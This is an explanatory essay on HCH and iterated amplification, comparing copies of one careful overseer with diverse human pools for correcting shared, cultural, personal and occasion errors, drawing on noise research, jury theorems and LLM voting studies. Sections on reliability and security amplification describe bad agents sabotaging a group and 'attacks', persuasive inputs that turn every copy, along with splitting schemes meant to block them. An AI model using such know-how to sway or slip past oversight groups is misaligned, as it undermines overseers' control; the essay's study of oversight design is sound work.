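# Which errors a mixed group of human overseers would correct, and which nearly all humans share

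## What HCH is, and four kinds of human error

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. One person answers questions with the help of unlimited copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies. Researchers use HCH to model ideal human judgment, meaning what a person would conclude with far more time and help than anyone really has. Such a model matters for overseeing AI systems whose work is too large or difficult for one person to check.

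All of the help in HCH comes from the same person, though. If that person tends to underestimate how long projects take, so does every copy. A group of different people would not all share one member's quirks, but they would still share the mistakes that nearly all humans make. How much a mixed group would improve on a group of copies therefore depends on how much human error is individual and how much is shared. To work that out, we need a definition of HCH and a way to sort errors.

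### Hugh and his machine

In the post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in January 2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano credits the recursive acronym HCH to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher.

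The process can be drawn as a tree. Each node is one copy working on one question, and the person being copied is the template human. Readers of the post asked how the recursion ends, since a Hugh who merely passes his question along creates an infinite chain in which nobody does any work. One commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh should answer whatever he can directly and split the rest into smaller questions. Given a mathematical conjecture, the top Hugh might see that three lemmas would settle it and ask for each one separately. The Hugh who gets the first lemma might need three more. Eventually a Hugh gets a lemma he can prove himself, and the results go back up the tree. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research group that studied such schemes, gives a simpler example. A node that gets 351 × 5019 can pass on 300 × 5019 and the other pieces as sub-questions,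 then add up the answers.

Another commenter proposed a limited version of the tree, with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thought each. It would have about 1.1 billion nodes, equivalent to one person working every day for some three million years. Christiano guessed that a slightly strengthened tree of this size could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. He added that most people were less optimistic, and the commenter objected that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

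An earlier post by Christiano, *implementing our considered judgment*, puts the idea more formally. Let J be an oracle that answers any question, and let R[J] be the answers a person would give after spending a few days on each question with access to J. If J = R[J], more reflection of this kind changes nothing, and J's answers represent the person's considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided its answers can be partly random. When questions lead back to themselves, more than one J can satisfy the definition, and Christiano accepted that ruling out the bad ones would take separate work.

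The construction works well for chess. To learn whether White can win from some position, the person lists White's moves and asks the oracle about the position after each. The person can recognize checkmate without the oracle, so correct answers build up from the bottom of the tree to the top, and the person supplies only the rules and a systematic procedure. Political economy is harder. Christiano observed that a four-year-old's considered judgment about it would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, since a four-year-old does not think to ask how to approach the question. He thought there was a good chance that adults have passed a threshold that the child has not. He conceded that if no such threshold exists, the child's failure strongly suggests that adults will fail too.

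He hedged his claims for HCH accordingly. He called it the best way he then knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", said it had plenty of problems, and placed his hopes in a human who is "suitably prudent and wise". *Epistemology of HCH* distinguishes this use of HCH, as an abstraction of enlightened judgment, from its uses as a guide to building systems and as a model of computation. Human error bears mainly on the first use, because a tree of copies can be a very powerful computer and still give prejudiced answers.

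Mistakes also spread through the tree. As Ought points out, a mistake by the person at the top spoils the whole answer, and a mistake lower down can do the same if the nodes that use the result are not careful enough. Adding nodes makes it more likely that at least one of them fails. More checking may well catch slips of attention, but every checker in HCH is a copy of the same template human, so a mistaken belief that this person holds on every occasion will look right to all of them.

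### Approximating the tree, and a rival ideal

Nobody can assemble a billion copies of Hugh, but Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification as a way to train an AI model toward the same result. A person splits a question into sub-questions, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to predict what this small team produces, and the process repeats. At first the model's answers are random and the person does all the work. Once the model can answer easy questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of that person. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the most direct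 version, imitative amplification, in which a model is continually trained to imitate a human who has access to the model. Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five toy tasks, such as finding distances in a network, but they used a hand-written program in place of the person, so they did not test the effects of human error. The method has no outside measure of a good answer and relies only on how the person divides questions and combines the replies, so nothing in the training corrects a mistake the person makes consistently.

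Extrapolated volition is a rival ideal that doesn't use the tree. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) defines it as what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The coherent version covers humankind as a whole and, in the later wording of Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, applies to whatever extent most people, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want the same things.

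HCH helps the person without changing them, whereas extrapolated volition changes the person in ways that could in principle remove even an error everyone shares. As *Epistemology of HCH* notes, extrapolated volition clarifies the target but doesn't explain how to build an AI that reaches it, while HCH at least describes a structure that engineers can try to approximate.

### Bias and noise

The natural place to start sorting human errors is the book *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. An extract, *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, describes teams of five at a shooting arcade. One team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye. This is bias, and it lets us predict that a sixth shot would probably land in the same place. Noise is the scatter among shots at the same target.

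For judgments expressed as numbers, the two combine in a simple equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose two judges estimate the same quantity, and one is 4 too high and the other 8 too high. Their average error, the bias, is 6. Each judge's error differs from that average by 2, so the noise is 2. The mean squared error is (16 + 64) / 2 = 40, which is the bias squared (36) plus the noise squared (4). The average of the two estimates is 6 too high, with a squared error of 36. Averaging removed the noise in this case but left the bias unchanged.

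*Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) explains the types of noise using doctors who outline tumours before radiation treatment. One doctor may draw larger outlines than a colleague in every case, a stable difference called level noise. Doctors may also differ in how they respond to particular kinds of tumour, which is pattern noise. And the same doctor may draw the same tumour differently when tired or rushed, which is occasion noise, a subset of pattern noise. A crowd of copies of one person can average out occasion noise, such as the effect of a bad afternoon, but not that person's stable differences from other judges, such as a lifelong habit.

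Psychologists use "bias" for a mechanism in one person's mind, while statisticians use it for the average error of a group. Wahid and colleagues note that a psychological bias can contribute to either term of the equation. It adds to statistical bias if people broadly share it and to noise if it shows up differently in different people. For example, everyone may favour evidence for what they already believe, but if people start from opposite beliefs, this habit pushes their answers in opposite directions, and a mixed group partly cancels the effect. A flaw that all humans have therefore leads to a shared error only if it pushes their answers in the same direction.

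### What a thousand guesses from one person are worth

In the last weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors to Holland Casino, a Dutch casino chain, could guess how many small objects filled a container shaped like a champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. Many guessed more than once. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) used the roughly 1.2 million entries to compare asking one person repeatedly with asking several people.

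They split the error of each guess into three parts, μ + u + v. Here μ is the bias of the whole population, u is the person's own stable bias, and v is random noise that changes from one guess to the next. If τ² is the variance of u across people and σ² the variance of v, the expected squared errors are:

- for the average of t guesses by one person: μ² + τ² + σ²/t
- for the average of T guesses by T different people: μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

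Only the last term of the first formula shrinks as t grows. Setting the two formulas equal and letting t grow without limit gives T = 1 + σ²/τ², the number of people whose guesses, one from each, average out to be as accurate as unlimited guesses from one person. After removing the effects of learning, van Dolder and van den Assem put this number between 1.46 and 1.57 for the players who guessed most often, and between 1.36 and 1.45 across all entries. Averaging one guess from each of two people is therefore more accurate than averaging any number of guesses from one person, because stable personal bias varied about twice as much as the random part.

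Waiting between guesses helped by lowering the correlation between a player's first two guesses, from above 0.8 when the player entered them together to about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart. Yet even with unlimited delays, endless guesses from one person were estimated to be worth slightly less than one guess each from two people. The researchers expect the gap between asking one person repeatedly and asking different people to be wider elsewhere, because everyone in this contest looked at the same container, while in most real problems people also differ in what they know.

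### Four layers of error

All of these players visited casinos in one country. The term μ therefore lumps together errors that all humans make and errors peculiar to that population. *Noise* does not separate them either. When Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, asked how noise differs between cultures, Kahneman said that he had no answer and would have liked to explore the question with more time. The model that follows adds a cultural layer, and that extension is this text's own:

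error of an answer = shared + cultural + personal + occasion

Forecasts of how many weeks a building project will need can contain four kinds of error. If nearly everyone guesses too low, that is a shared error (also called a species-wide bias), which most members of any human pool make in the same direction. If people from one country guess lower still because builders there advertise optimistic schedules, that is a cultural error, which is common in one culture but not in others. If a particular forecaster always adds too much for bad weather and others from the same country do not, that is a personal error. If the same forecaster gives a different figure after a sleepless night, the difference is an occasion error.

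For a given question, the shared error is a fixed number. The other three vary around zero, each with its own standard deviation. If a pool gives n answers from m people in k cultures, spread evenly, and someone averages them, the expected squared error is

shared² + cultural²/k + personal²/m + occasion²/n

where the last three symbols stand for standard deviations. Now put in some invented numbers: a shared bias of 10, and standard deviations of 6 for culture, 12 for the person and 8 for the occasion.

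| Who answers | Shared | Cultural | Personal | Occasion | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, once | 100 | 36 | 144 | 64 | 344 |
| Copies of one person, 1,000 independent answers | 100 | 36 | 144 | 0.06 | about 280 |
| 1,000 people of one culture | 100 | 36 | 0.14 | 0.06 | about 136 |
| 1,000 people, evenly from 20 cultures | 100 | 1.8 | 0.14 | 0.06 | about 102 |
| Unlimited people and cultures | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

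A thousand copies of one person remove less than a fifth of the error. Replacing them with a thousand different people from the same culture removes about half of what is left. Spreading those thousand people over 20 cultures brings the error almost down to 100, the floor that adding more people cannot lower. Variety also matters more than headcount, since twenty people, one from each of 20 cultures, have an error of about 112, well below that of a thousand people from a single culture.

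The figure for copies, if anything, understates their error, because it assumes that each copy answers on a separate occasion, in its own mood and with its own train of thought. In *implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano instead holds the person and the surroundings fixed, so that every consultation is "the same two days unfolding over and over again". Such copies would all give the same answer to the same question, so the expected squared error would stay at 344 however many there were. But both figures assume that the template human is drawn at random. A carefully chosen template might have a smaller personal error, or even one that happens to offset the shared bias.

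The example's ratio of personal to occasion error is close to what van Dolder and van den Assem measured. By their formula, unlimited independent answers from the copies in the example are worth 1.44 people of the same culture. But the example's shared bias is proportionally larger than the bias in the casino data. There, the typical guess (the geometric mean) was 19 percent too low in 2013, 32 percent too low in 2014 and 86 percent too high in 2015. Squared on the study's logarithmic scale, those misses amount to between 1 and 11 percent of the error of a single first guess, against 29 percent in the example. The direction also changed between years, so the bias came from the particular question rather than from a general human tendency to guess low. One guessing game cannot establish the proportion for moral or political questions, but it is a reason not to read the 100 in the table as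 an estimate.

### What the model assumes

The model's main assumption is that answers are numbers and that someone averages them. Voting on yes-or-no questions follows different arithmetic. Even with numbers, the kind of average matters a great deal. In the casino contests, the arithmetic mean overshot the truth by 346 to 911 percent because a few enormous guesses raised it, while the geometric mean came far closer. When errors multiply rather than add, the four layers make sense only on a logarithmic scale.

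The model also assumes that the layers are independent of one another, that every answer has equal weight, and that people answer alone. Once people talk, one confident speaker's personal error can spread to the rest, and adding members then reduces error much less than the table shows. The model also treats cultures as separate, but twenty countries whose citizens went to similar schools and read the same websites may be equivalent to only three or four separate cultures. Finally, the model assumes there is a right answer to measure error against, which is much less certain for values than for building schedules.

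Some of the errors that nearly all living people share may not be permanent. An era-wide error is one that nearly everyone alive at one time makes but people of other times do not. A pool of living people cannot average it away, however many cultures the pool covers, and only a comparison with people of another period could distinguish it from a species-wide bias.

Finally, HCH's nodes split questions, reason about the parts and build on each other's answers instead of averaging them, which can make a shared error larger or smaller. If each of ten levels passes up a figure 10 percent lower than it should, and the shortfalls multiply, the top of the tree receives about 35 percent of the correct value. But a node might also notice that forecasts from below are usually too low and adjust for it. The floor of 100 is a limit on averaging, so a group that reasons together could end up above or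 below it.

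## The case for copying one careful person

Christiano's case for HCH requires a template human who is careful, honest and willing to accept correction, and a method that stops this person's occasional mistakes from spreading. The builders can choose this person from everyone available, brief them on the known dangers and test them at length. With a mixed pool, they would have to do the same for every member. Copies also have the same goals from the start. If many copies of himself worked on one problem, Christiano would expect each to make an honest effort to help the group and to point out its mistakes.

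Splitting hard questions into easy ones helps too, since a careful person seldom gets a very easy question wrong.

### Outvoting a bad copy

Even rare failures add up as the tree grows. If ten copies each make one decision, with a 1 percent chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one bad failure is nearly 10 percent. If these teams are combined into bigger teams, failure soon becomes almost certain. Christiano's answer, which he calls reliability amplification, resembles the standard computing trick of running the same calculation three times and taking the majority result.

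Let ε be the chance that a randomly sampled agent is bad, meaning that it would work against the group. The procedure for a single decision is:

1. Sample three agents.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each propose an action.
3. Hold an approval vote, in which each agent can approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

Suppose ε is 1 percent. All three agents are good about 97 percent of the time, one is bad about 2.9 percent of the time, and two or three are bad about 0.03 percent of the time. If the group picked a proposal at random, it would choose the bad one in a third of the cases with one bad agent, and the overall failure rate would still be 1 percent. If the two good agents in those cases always recognize the bad proposal, the group fails only when two or more agents are bad, and the failure rate falls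 to about 3ε², or 0.03 percent.

That is the best case, but good agents who do only somewhat better than chance still help. If they let the bad proposal through one time in six instead of one time in three, each round roughly halves the failure rate. Ten rounds would cut it about a thousandfold, although each round triples the number of agents.

Longer projects are harder because three good agents may propose three different first steps, each belonging to a different plan. Once the group votes for one step, only the agent who proposed it knows how to continue, so the other two cannot take over if that agent fails later. The agents therefore need to work out a common plan that any of them could carry on.

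Even for a single decision, the good agents must be able to agree on an answer. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents who each pick one at random. Three agents will nearly always give three different answers. If the agents with good answers can't reach agreement, they have no way to single out the bad answer, and the failure rate can't go below 1 percent. Copies probably have an advantage over strangers here, because people with the same tastes and habits should more easily settle on one of many acceptable answers.

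The agents' abilities must also be roughly balanced. A bad agent who is much cleverer than the other two could propose something with a flaw they cannot see, or sway the choice between the other two agents' proposals toward the worse one. Copies of one person come close to meeting this condition automatically.

This talking and voting takes time away from the question, so it makes the group somewhat less capable. Splitting up tasks makes the group more capable but less reliable. Alternating the two leads to progress only if splitting adds more ability than the group loses by voting to restore the lost reliability. Christiano thought this quite plausible but far from certain.

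The scheme deals only with random failures. ε is the chance of sampling a bad agent, and Christiano counts an agent as good only if it behaves well on every input. Readers of his proposal noticed that voting makes things worse on a question that copies usually get wrong. If each of three copies fails 80 percent of the time, the majority fails about 90 percent of the time.

### When one argument fools every copy

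Christiano acknowledges this limit. On one day in a million, he might feel an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed, and a group of his copies could overrule the one who felt it. But a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the group will persuade ten copies if they all hear it. He calls such an input an attack, and he uses "security amplification" for the problem of making a group harder to attack than any of its members.

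His remedy is to make sure that no single copy ever sees anything complicated enough to mislead it. This requires a measure of complexity, and he offers a rough one:

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

Here μ(Q) is the probability that Christiano would come up with the question Q if someone asked him to pick a question at random. He imagines that half the time he would think of a larger question and pick one of its sub-questions. A sub-question that comes up in many different inquiries therefore counts as simple. For example, "when did this happen?" could come from asking whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If the group keeps splitting questions this way, each copy ends up with only very simple ones. If even the simplest attack on a person is more complex than those questions, no copy ever encounters an attack. Christiano was sure that this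 definition of complexity would need replacing.

Christiano also thought that people could test the simple questions directly. Someone who writes a question every thirty seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. If they aim for trouble instead of writing at random, they might find attacks ten to a thousand times as often. By this reckoning, they could feasibly check whether 100 million random questions include an attack. He felt fairly safe relying on a careful overseer at that scale, but quite unsafe at a scale of 10³⁰.

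Suppose the template human fails badly on reading the words "not playing solitaire". Christiano's scheme might prevent this by splitting the message among copies, so that none has to read all of it. One copy receives a sentence as a list of words, where each word stands for another copy who has seen it and can answer questions about it. Other copies work out what the sentence asserts. The group could then understand the message without anyone reading the dangerous phrase.

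The drawback is that some abilities are lost when work is split into small pieces. A person who has learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence but cannot break the skill down into small steps. Christiano credits this example to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals. If no copy may look at a whole sentence, translations get worse, and after enough rounds the group may only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. In effect, the original person is replaced by an overseer who can answer only the billion or so most common questions. Christiano was willing to accept this if enough such overseers together could still learn whatever they needed from the outside world. He later added that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that this way of splitting up the work clearly could not succeed on its own.

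Ordinary bias is a further difficulty, because even simple judgments can be biased. Christiano acknowledges that the splitting may stop at intuitions a person can form in twenty seconds but cannot explain further, and that some of these may be very unreliable. If the template human has a slightly wrong intuition about how people respond to punishment, for example, every node that deals with the subject will use it, however simple the question.

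Christiano also considers an argument that convinces a copy and still looks convincing when the copy reviews why it was convinced, and at every further level of review. No amount of splitting would remove its influence. He had trouble thinking of a plainly wrong argument with this property, and was not sure that it would count as a weakness if one existed. But a settled prejudice might well have this property, since its holder can find the reasons for it sound at every level of review.

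### A civilization of Pauls

Yudkowsky raises a more general doubt in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. He imagines a neural network that chooses somewhat better moves in the board game Go the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to produce the result of the long run immediately, runs that one even longer, and repeats the process. This works only until the original method stops improving, because nothing outside the process checks whether the moves win games. Similarly, Yudkowsky argues, amplifying a person works only if that person could become very smart in the limit.

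Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He did not see this as a strong objection, because he thought that humans, even those with only a short time to think, would "eventually converge to good enough answers" to the questions we face.

Yudkowsky partly agreed. He wrote that the difficulty would be smaller if the system amounted to a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos, and that such a civilization "could do nice things", though it could still go wrong in the ways that civilizations do. But he doubted that the actual proposal would produce one. The simulated people could work for only one day each, because nobody could collect enough training examples of people working for a month. As he understood the plan, they would also start out less intelligent than Christiano, and perhaps less so than the average person.

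He asked how copies who can barely learn algebra in a day would ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. They might do it by following a procedure none of them understood, but then their good intentions would not influence the result. Christiano replied that the way to settle the question was to run experiments, and that he expected success on tasks that looked even harder to him.

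Yudkowsky's concession supports copying one careful person, but it concerns goodwill and competence. A civilization of Pauls could do nice things and still all believe something false. Whether "good enough answers" include correct answers to disputed questions depends a lot on how the copies could discover their mistakes. In mathematics they can check a proof line by line. Without such a check, convergence means only that the answer has stopped changing, and it may have stopped at the template human's bias.

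### How copies could differ

Suppose several copies estimate a number, their errors have a variance of σ², and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where n is the number of copies. If ρ is 0, ten copies cut the variance to a tenth. If ρ is 0.5, no number of copies can cut it by more than half. Exact copies in identical surroundings have a ρ of 1, so neither averaging nor voting achieves anything.

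Reliability amplification therefore depends on the copies differing in some way. They could receive the question in different words, split it up differently, or take different roles, with one proposing an answer and another looking for flaws in it.

Imperfect imitation can also make copies of one person differ. The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor considered an AI system that has to predict a person without knowing everything about them. If the system can't tell what Bob's favourite colour is, it will sometimes predict blue and sometimes green. Taylor suggested thinking of a large computation built from such predictions as a collaboration among clones of Bob, each with a slightly different psychology. She reported that Christiano was optimistic that this version would be useful. In her example of what can go wrong, Bob would answer 0 to one question and 1 to another, but the system can't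 tell which is which. The real Bob's answers always add up to 1, but if the system draws each answer separately, its answers add up to 0 or 2 half the time.

A majority vote among varied clones can correct an error that only a minority of them make. But the clones vary only where the system is uncertain about Bob. If the system has learned that Bob underestimates how long building projects take, all the clones will underestimate too. The more the system learns about Bob, the more alike the clones become, and the fewer errors voting can correct.

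### What a second guess is worth

Psychologists can measure how much one person's errors vary by asking the same question twice. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people general-knowledge questions, then asked some for a second guess immediately and others three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Vul and Pashler estimated that adding an immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as adding a guess from someone else, and that adding one three weeks later improved it about a third as much. A preregistered replication in 2014 did not find the benefit of waiting.

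Van Dolder and van den Assem tested the idea on a far larger scale, using Dutch casino contests in which visitors guessed how many objects were in a container. Among the roughly 60,000 players who guessed more than once in 2013, the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale was 3.12 for the first guess, 2.73 for the second and 2.47 for the average of the two. The table shows how many different people, guessing once each, would be as accurate as one person guessing repeatedly. The ranges cover different years and groups of players.

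| Guesses averaged from one person | Equivalent number of people | Same, with learning removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.44 to 1.66 | 1.34 to 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.63 to 1.96 | 1.43 to 1.49 |
| Unlimited (estimated) | 1.59 to 2.06 | 1.46 to 1.57 |

Unlimited guesses from one person match two from different people only when learning is included, and then barely and in the most favourable samples. Waiting between guesses made averaging more useful. Averaging a player's first two guesses reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 percent when the player entered them together, and by about 30 percent when they were more than five weeks apart. This is probably because the later guess more often fell on the opposite side of the truth from the first. It did so over 25 percent of the time after several weeks, compared with about 15 percent for simultaneous guesses.

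These numbers measure only repetition, but HCH can also split a question into parts. A tree of copies could separately estimate the volume of the container, the size of one object and the space between objects, then combine the results. The players' second guesses were better than their first, which suggests that further thought can reduce a person's stable error as well as their random error. This evidence is weak, because players could talk to one another between guesses.

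Van Dolder and van den Assem recommend repeated guesses mainly for cases where only one person can make a well-informed estimate. A defender of HCH might say that wisdom is such a case and that a second person would be a poor substitute for the best available template, but the second person can be a good deal worse and still help. Suppose two people have independent personal errors, and averaging unlimited copies of each has removed the random errors. Weighting the two people equally is then more accurate than using the first alone, as long as the second person's average squared personal error is less than three times the first's. Choosing one template makes sense only if the second person's error is larger than that, or if the two people would work together badly.

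### A million moves without an error

Language models provide a more direct test of copies that divide up work and check one another. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used copies of one small model, gpt-4.1-mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each copy handled a single move. It received the rules, a strategy that always works, the previous move and the current position, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of all the others.

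If a copy is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, then the right answer wins a race to get k votes ahead with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.999, a single chain of copies without voting would have almost no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance of a perfect solution to about 35 percent, and a lead of three would raise it to about 99.9 percent. The actual system completed every move correctly.

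The formula assumes that copies fail independently. In an early check of two runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But when Meyerson and colleagues looked at the whole puzzle and accepted long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than the one or two expected by chance. They suspected that such answers were signs of confused reasoning, and the error rate did rise to about 10 percent once an answer passed roughly 700 tokens (word fragments). So they discarded every answer that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format and sampled again, which reduced the number of shared failures.

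One move still needed 18 votes. Some copies mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and made the same illegal move. They disagreed about where the disk ended up in the stack, so their votes split between two wrong answers. The right answer eventually took the lead and kept it as the researchers drew more samples. The method requires the right answer to be the most common one for every move, because otherwise extra votes make the mistake more certain.

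Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found moves of this kind in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places along a line. They again supplied a winning strategy and required a lead of three votes. With o4-mini, voting solved 76 percent of puzzles with 11 checkers on each side, 16 percent with 12, and none with 13, although that last puzzle takes only 195 moves. Most moves caused almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, usually because it miscounted a long row of identical checkers. On its hardest moves, o4-mini tended to leave out a checker, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. The hard moves also largely differed between models, so these errors closely resemble personal errors in humans. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining several models might help, but they did not try it.

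The same model did give better answers with a different method. When copies disagreed about a move, the model predicted eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it, and the system took a vote among the predictions for the disputed move. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers from zero to 76 percent, using nearly five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. Copies can thus correct even a consistent error if they approach the question from different directions. This supports Christiano's view, but it offers less support for security amplification, because the method works by showing each copy more of the problem and security amplification shows each copy less.

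In both puzzles, every move follows from rules that the researchers put in the prompt. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied questions whose answers are harder to check. Across five benchmarks, polling a model's answers gave no consistent improvement over a single answer, even at 25 times the cost. A later version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, reports that asking many different models usually did not help either, because they often made the same mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a group of them may be less diverse than it looks. A group of people from different cultures could still do better.

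## The case for using many different people

Unlike copies of one person, different people can outvote a mistake that only some of them make, and one of them may see a way forward where another is stuck. Political theorists have studied the voting advantage in juries and electorates, and engineers have studied it in software that must not fail. Both found that a large vote removes an error only if fewer than half of the pool would make it.

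### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is objectively correct. He assumed that every voter is right with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. It follows that a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and that this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. For an odd number of voters n, the chance of a correct majority is

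Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. The same formula shows what happens if the voters are usually wrong.

| Voters | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

An onlooker could not tell the two groups of 101 apart by counting votes, because both would typically split about 61 to 40, one for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. When people share an error on a yes-or-no question, p, each person's chance of being right, is below one half, and a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer.

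The political philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, mention a reason to think that such cases can't last. A voter who learned that he was usually wrong could reverse all his judgments and be usually right. But a person who is right about most things and wrong about a few would be wrong more often if he reversed everything, so he would need to know which questions he gets wrong.

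Condorcet also assumed that all voters are equally likely to be right, which matters a lot when comparing a group with one carefully chosen template human. Suppose the template is right 90 percent of the time, and the builders add two people who are each right 60 percent of the time. A majority of the three is right only 79 percent of the time. If the two added people are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 93 percent of the time. A group of people who are each right 60 percent of the time needs about forty members to match the template. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats such differences in competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups decide better.

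One remedy is to give better judges more weight. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that, when voters are independent, the best rule weights each vote by the voter's competence and gives a negative weight to anyone who is usually wrong. A correctly weighted pool that includes the template can't do worse than the template alone, since it could give everyone else a weight of zero. But to set the weights correctly, someone has to know how good each person's judgment is.

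### Why a huge group can still be wrong

Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but they reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. They object to the combination of Condorcet's assumptions.

Secret ballots prevent voters from influencing one another, but they don't make votes statistically independent. Jurors, for example, hear the same witnesses and sit in the same hot room. If one juror reaches the right verdict, the evidence was probably good, so the other jurors are more likely to be right too.

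Across a broad class of trials, it is plausible that each juror is more likely right than wrong, but these common causes make it implausible that jurors err independently. Independence becomes plausible if we hold the causes fixed and look only at trials with exactly this evidence, in exactly this room, but then we can no longer assume that each juror is more likely right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security recording, and nearly every juror in trials like that will get it wrong.

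So they replace the competence assumption with a weaker one. A voter's chance of being right varies from problem to problem, and it is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. For example, problems on which people are right 70 percent of the time are at least as common as problems on which they are right 30 percent of the time. If voters are independent on each particular problem, larger groups are then more reliable on average, but their reliability approaches

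P(problem is easy) + ½ × P(problem is neutral)

A problem is easy if more than half of people would get it right, neutral if exactly half would, and misleading if fewer than half would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, as the number of voters grows without limit, the group becomes "as good as the facts". Adding voters improves the majority's accuracy only on average across problems. On misleading problems, each added voter makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

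This case for a mixed pool is more modest than Condorcet's, but I think a more robust one requires asking how the pool's members resemble each other.

### How many judges a crowd is worth

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, worked out how much resemblance a large group can tolerate. His result covers majority votes, averages of numerical estimates and many other rules. As the population grows, the group's answer converges on the truth if three conditions hold:

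- The average covariance between different voters' errors shrinks to zero.
- The average variance of a single voter's error grows more slowly than the population, if it grows at all.
- Each voter's expected vote points to the right answer.

The covariance condition can hold even when some voters' errors are strongly correlated. For instance, if people's errors are correlated only with their friends' errors, the condition holds as long as the average number of friends grows more slowly than the population. Errors that run in opposite directions help even more, and in Pivato's view a group cannot have too much negative correlation.

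Pivato's condition is harder to meet with shared cultures than with friendships. Suppose a pool contains k cultures of equal size, and the errors of two people have a covariance of c if they share a culture and zero otherwise. In a large pool, about one pair in k shares a culture, so the average covariance is about c/k. With 20 cultures, doubling the number of people leaves the average at about c/20. To meet the condition, the builders would have to keep adding cultures, and the number of cultures in the world is limited.

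A simple formula converts correlation into a headcount. If every two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n answers is σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), as it was for copies. The average of m independent answers would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

However large n becomes, m never exceeds 1/ρ.

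| Correlation between two people | 10 people are worth | 100 people are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

For the most frequent players in the Dutch casino contests, the same formula gives a correlation of 0.64 to 0.68 between one person's successive errors. Replacing copies with different people helps because it lowers ρ. Once the group passes a certain size, lowering ρ further helps much more than adding people.

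A bias common to everyone is a separate problem, because ρ doesn't measure it. Pivato defines covariance by how far each vote departs from that voter's own expected vote, so a thousand people who all lean the same way can still count as independent. He therefore needs his condition on expected votes as well as the one on covariance.

### Programs that fail together

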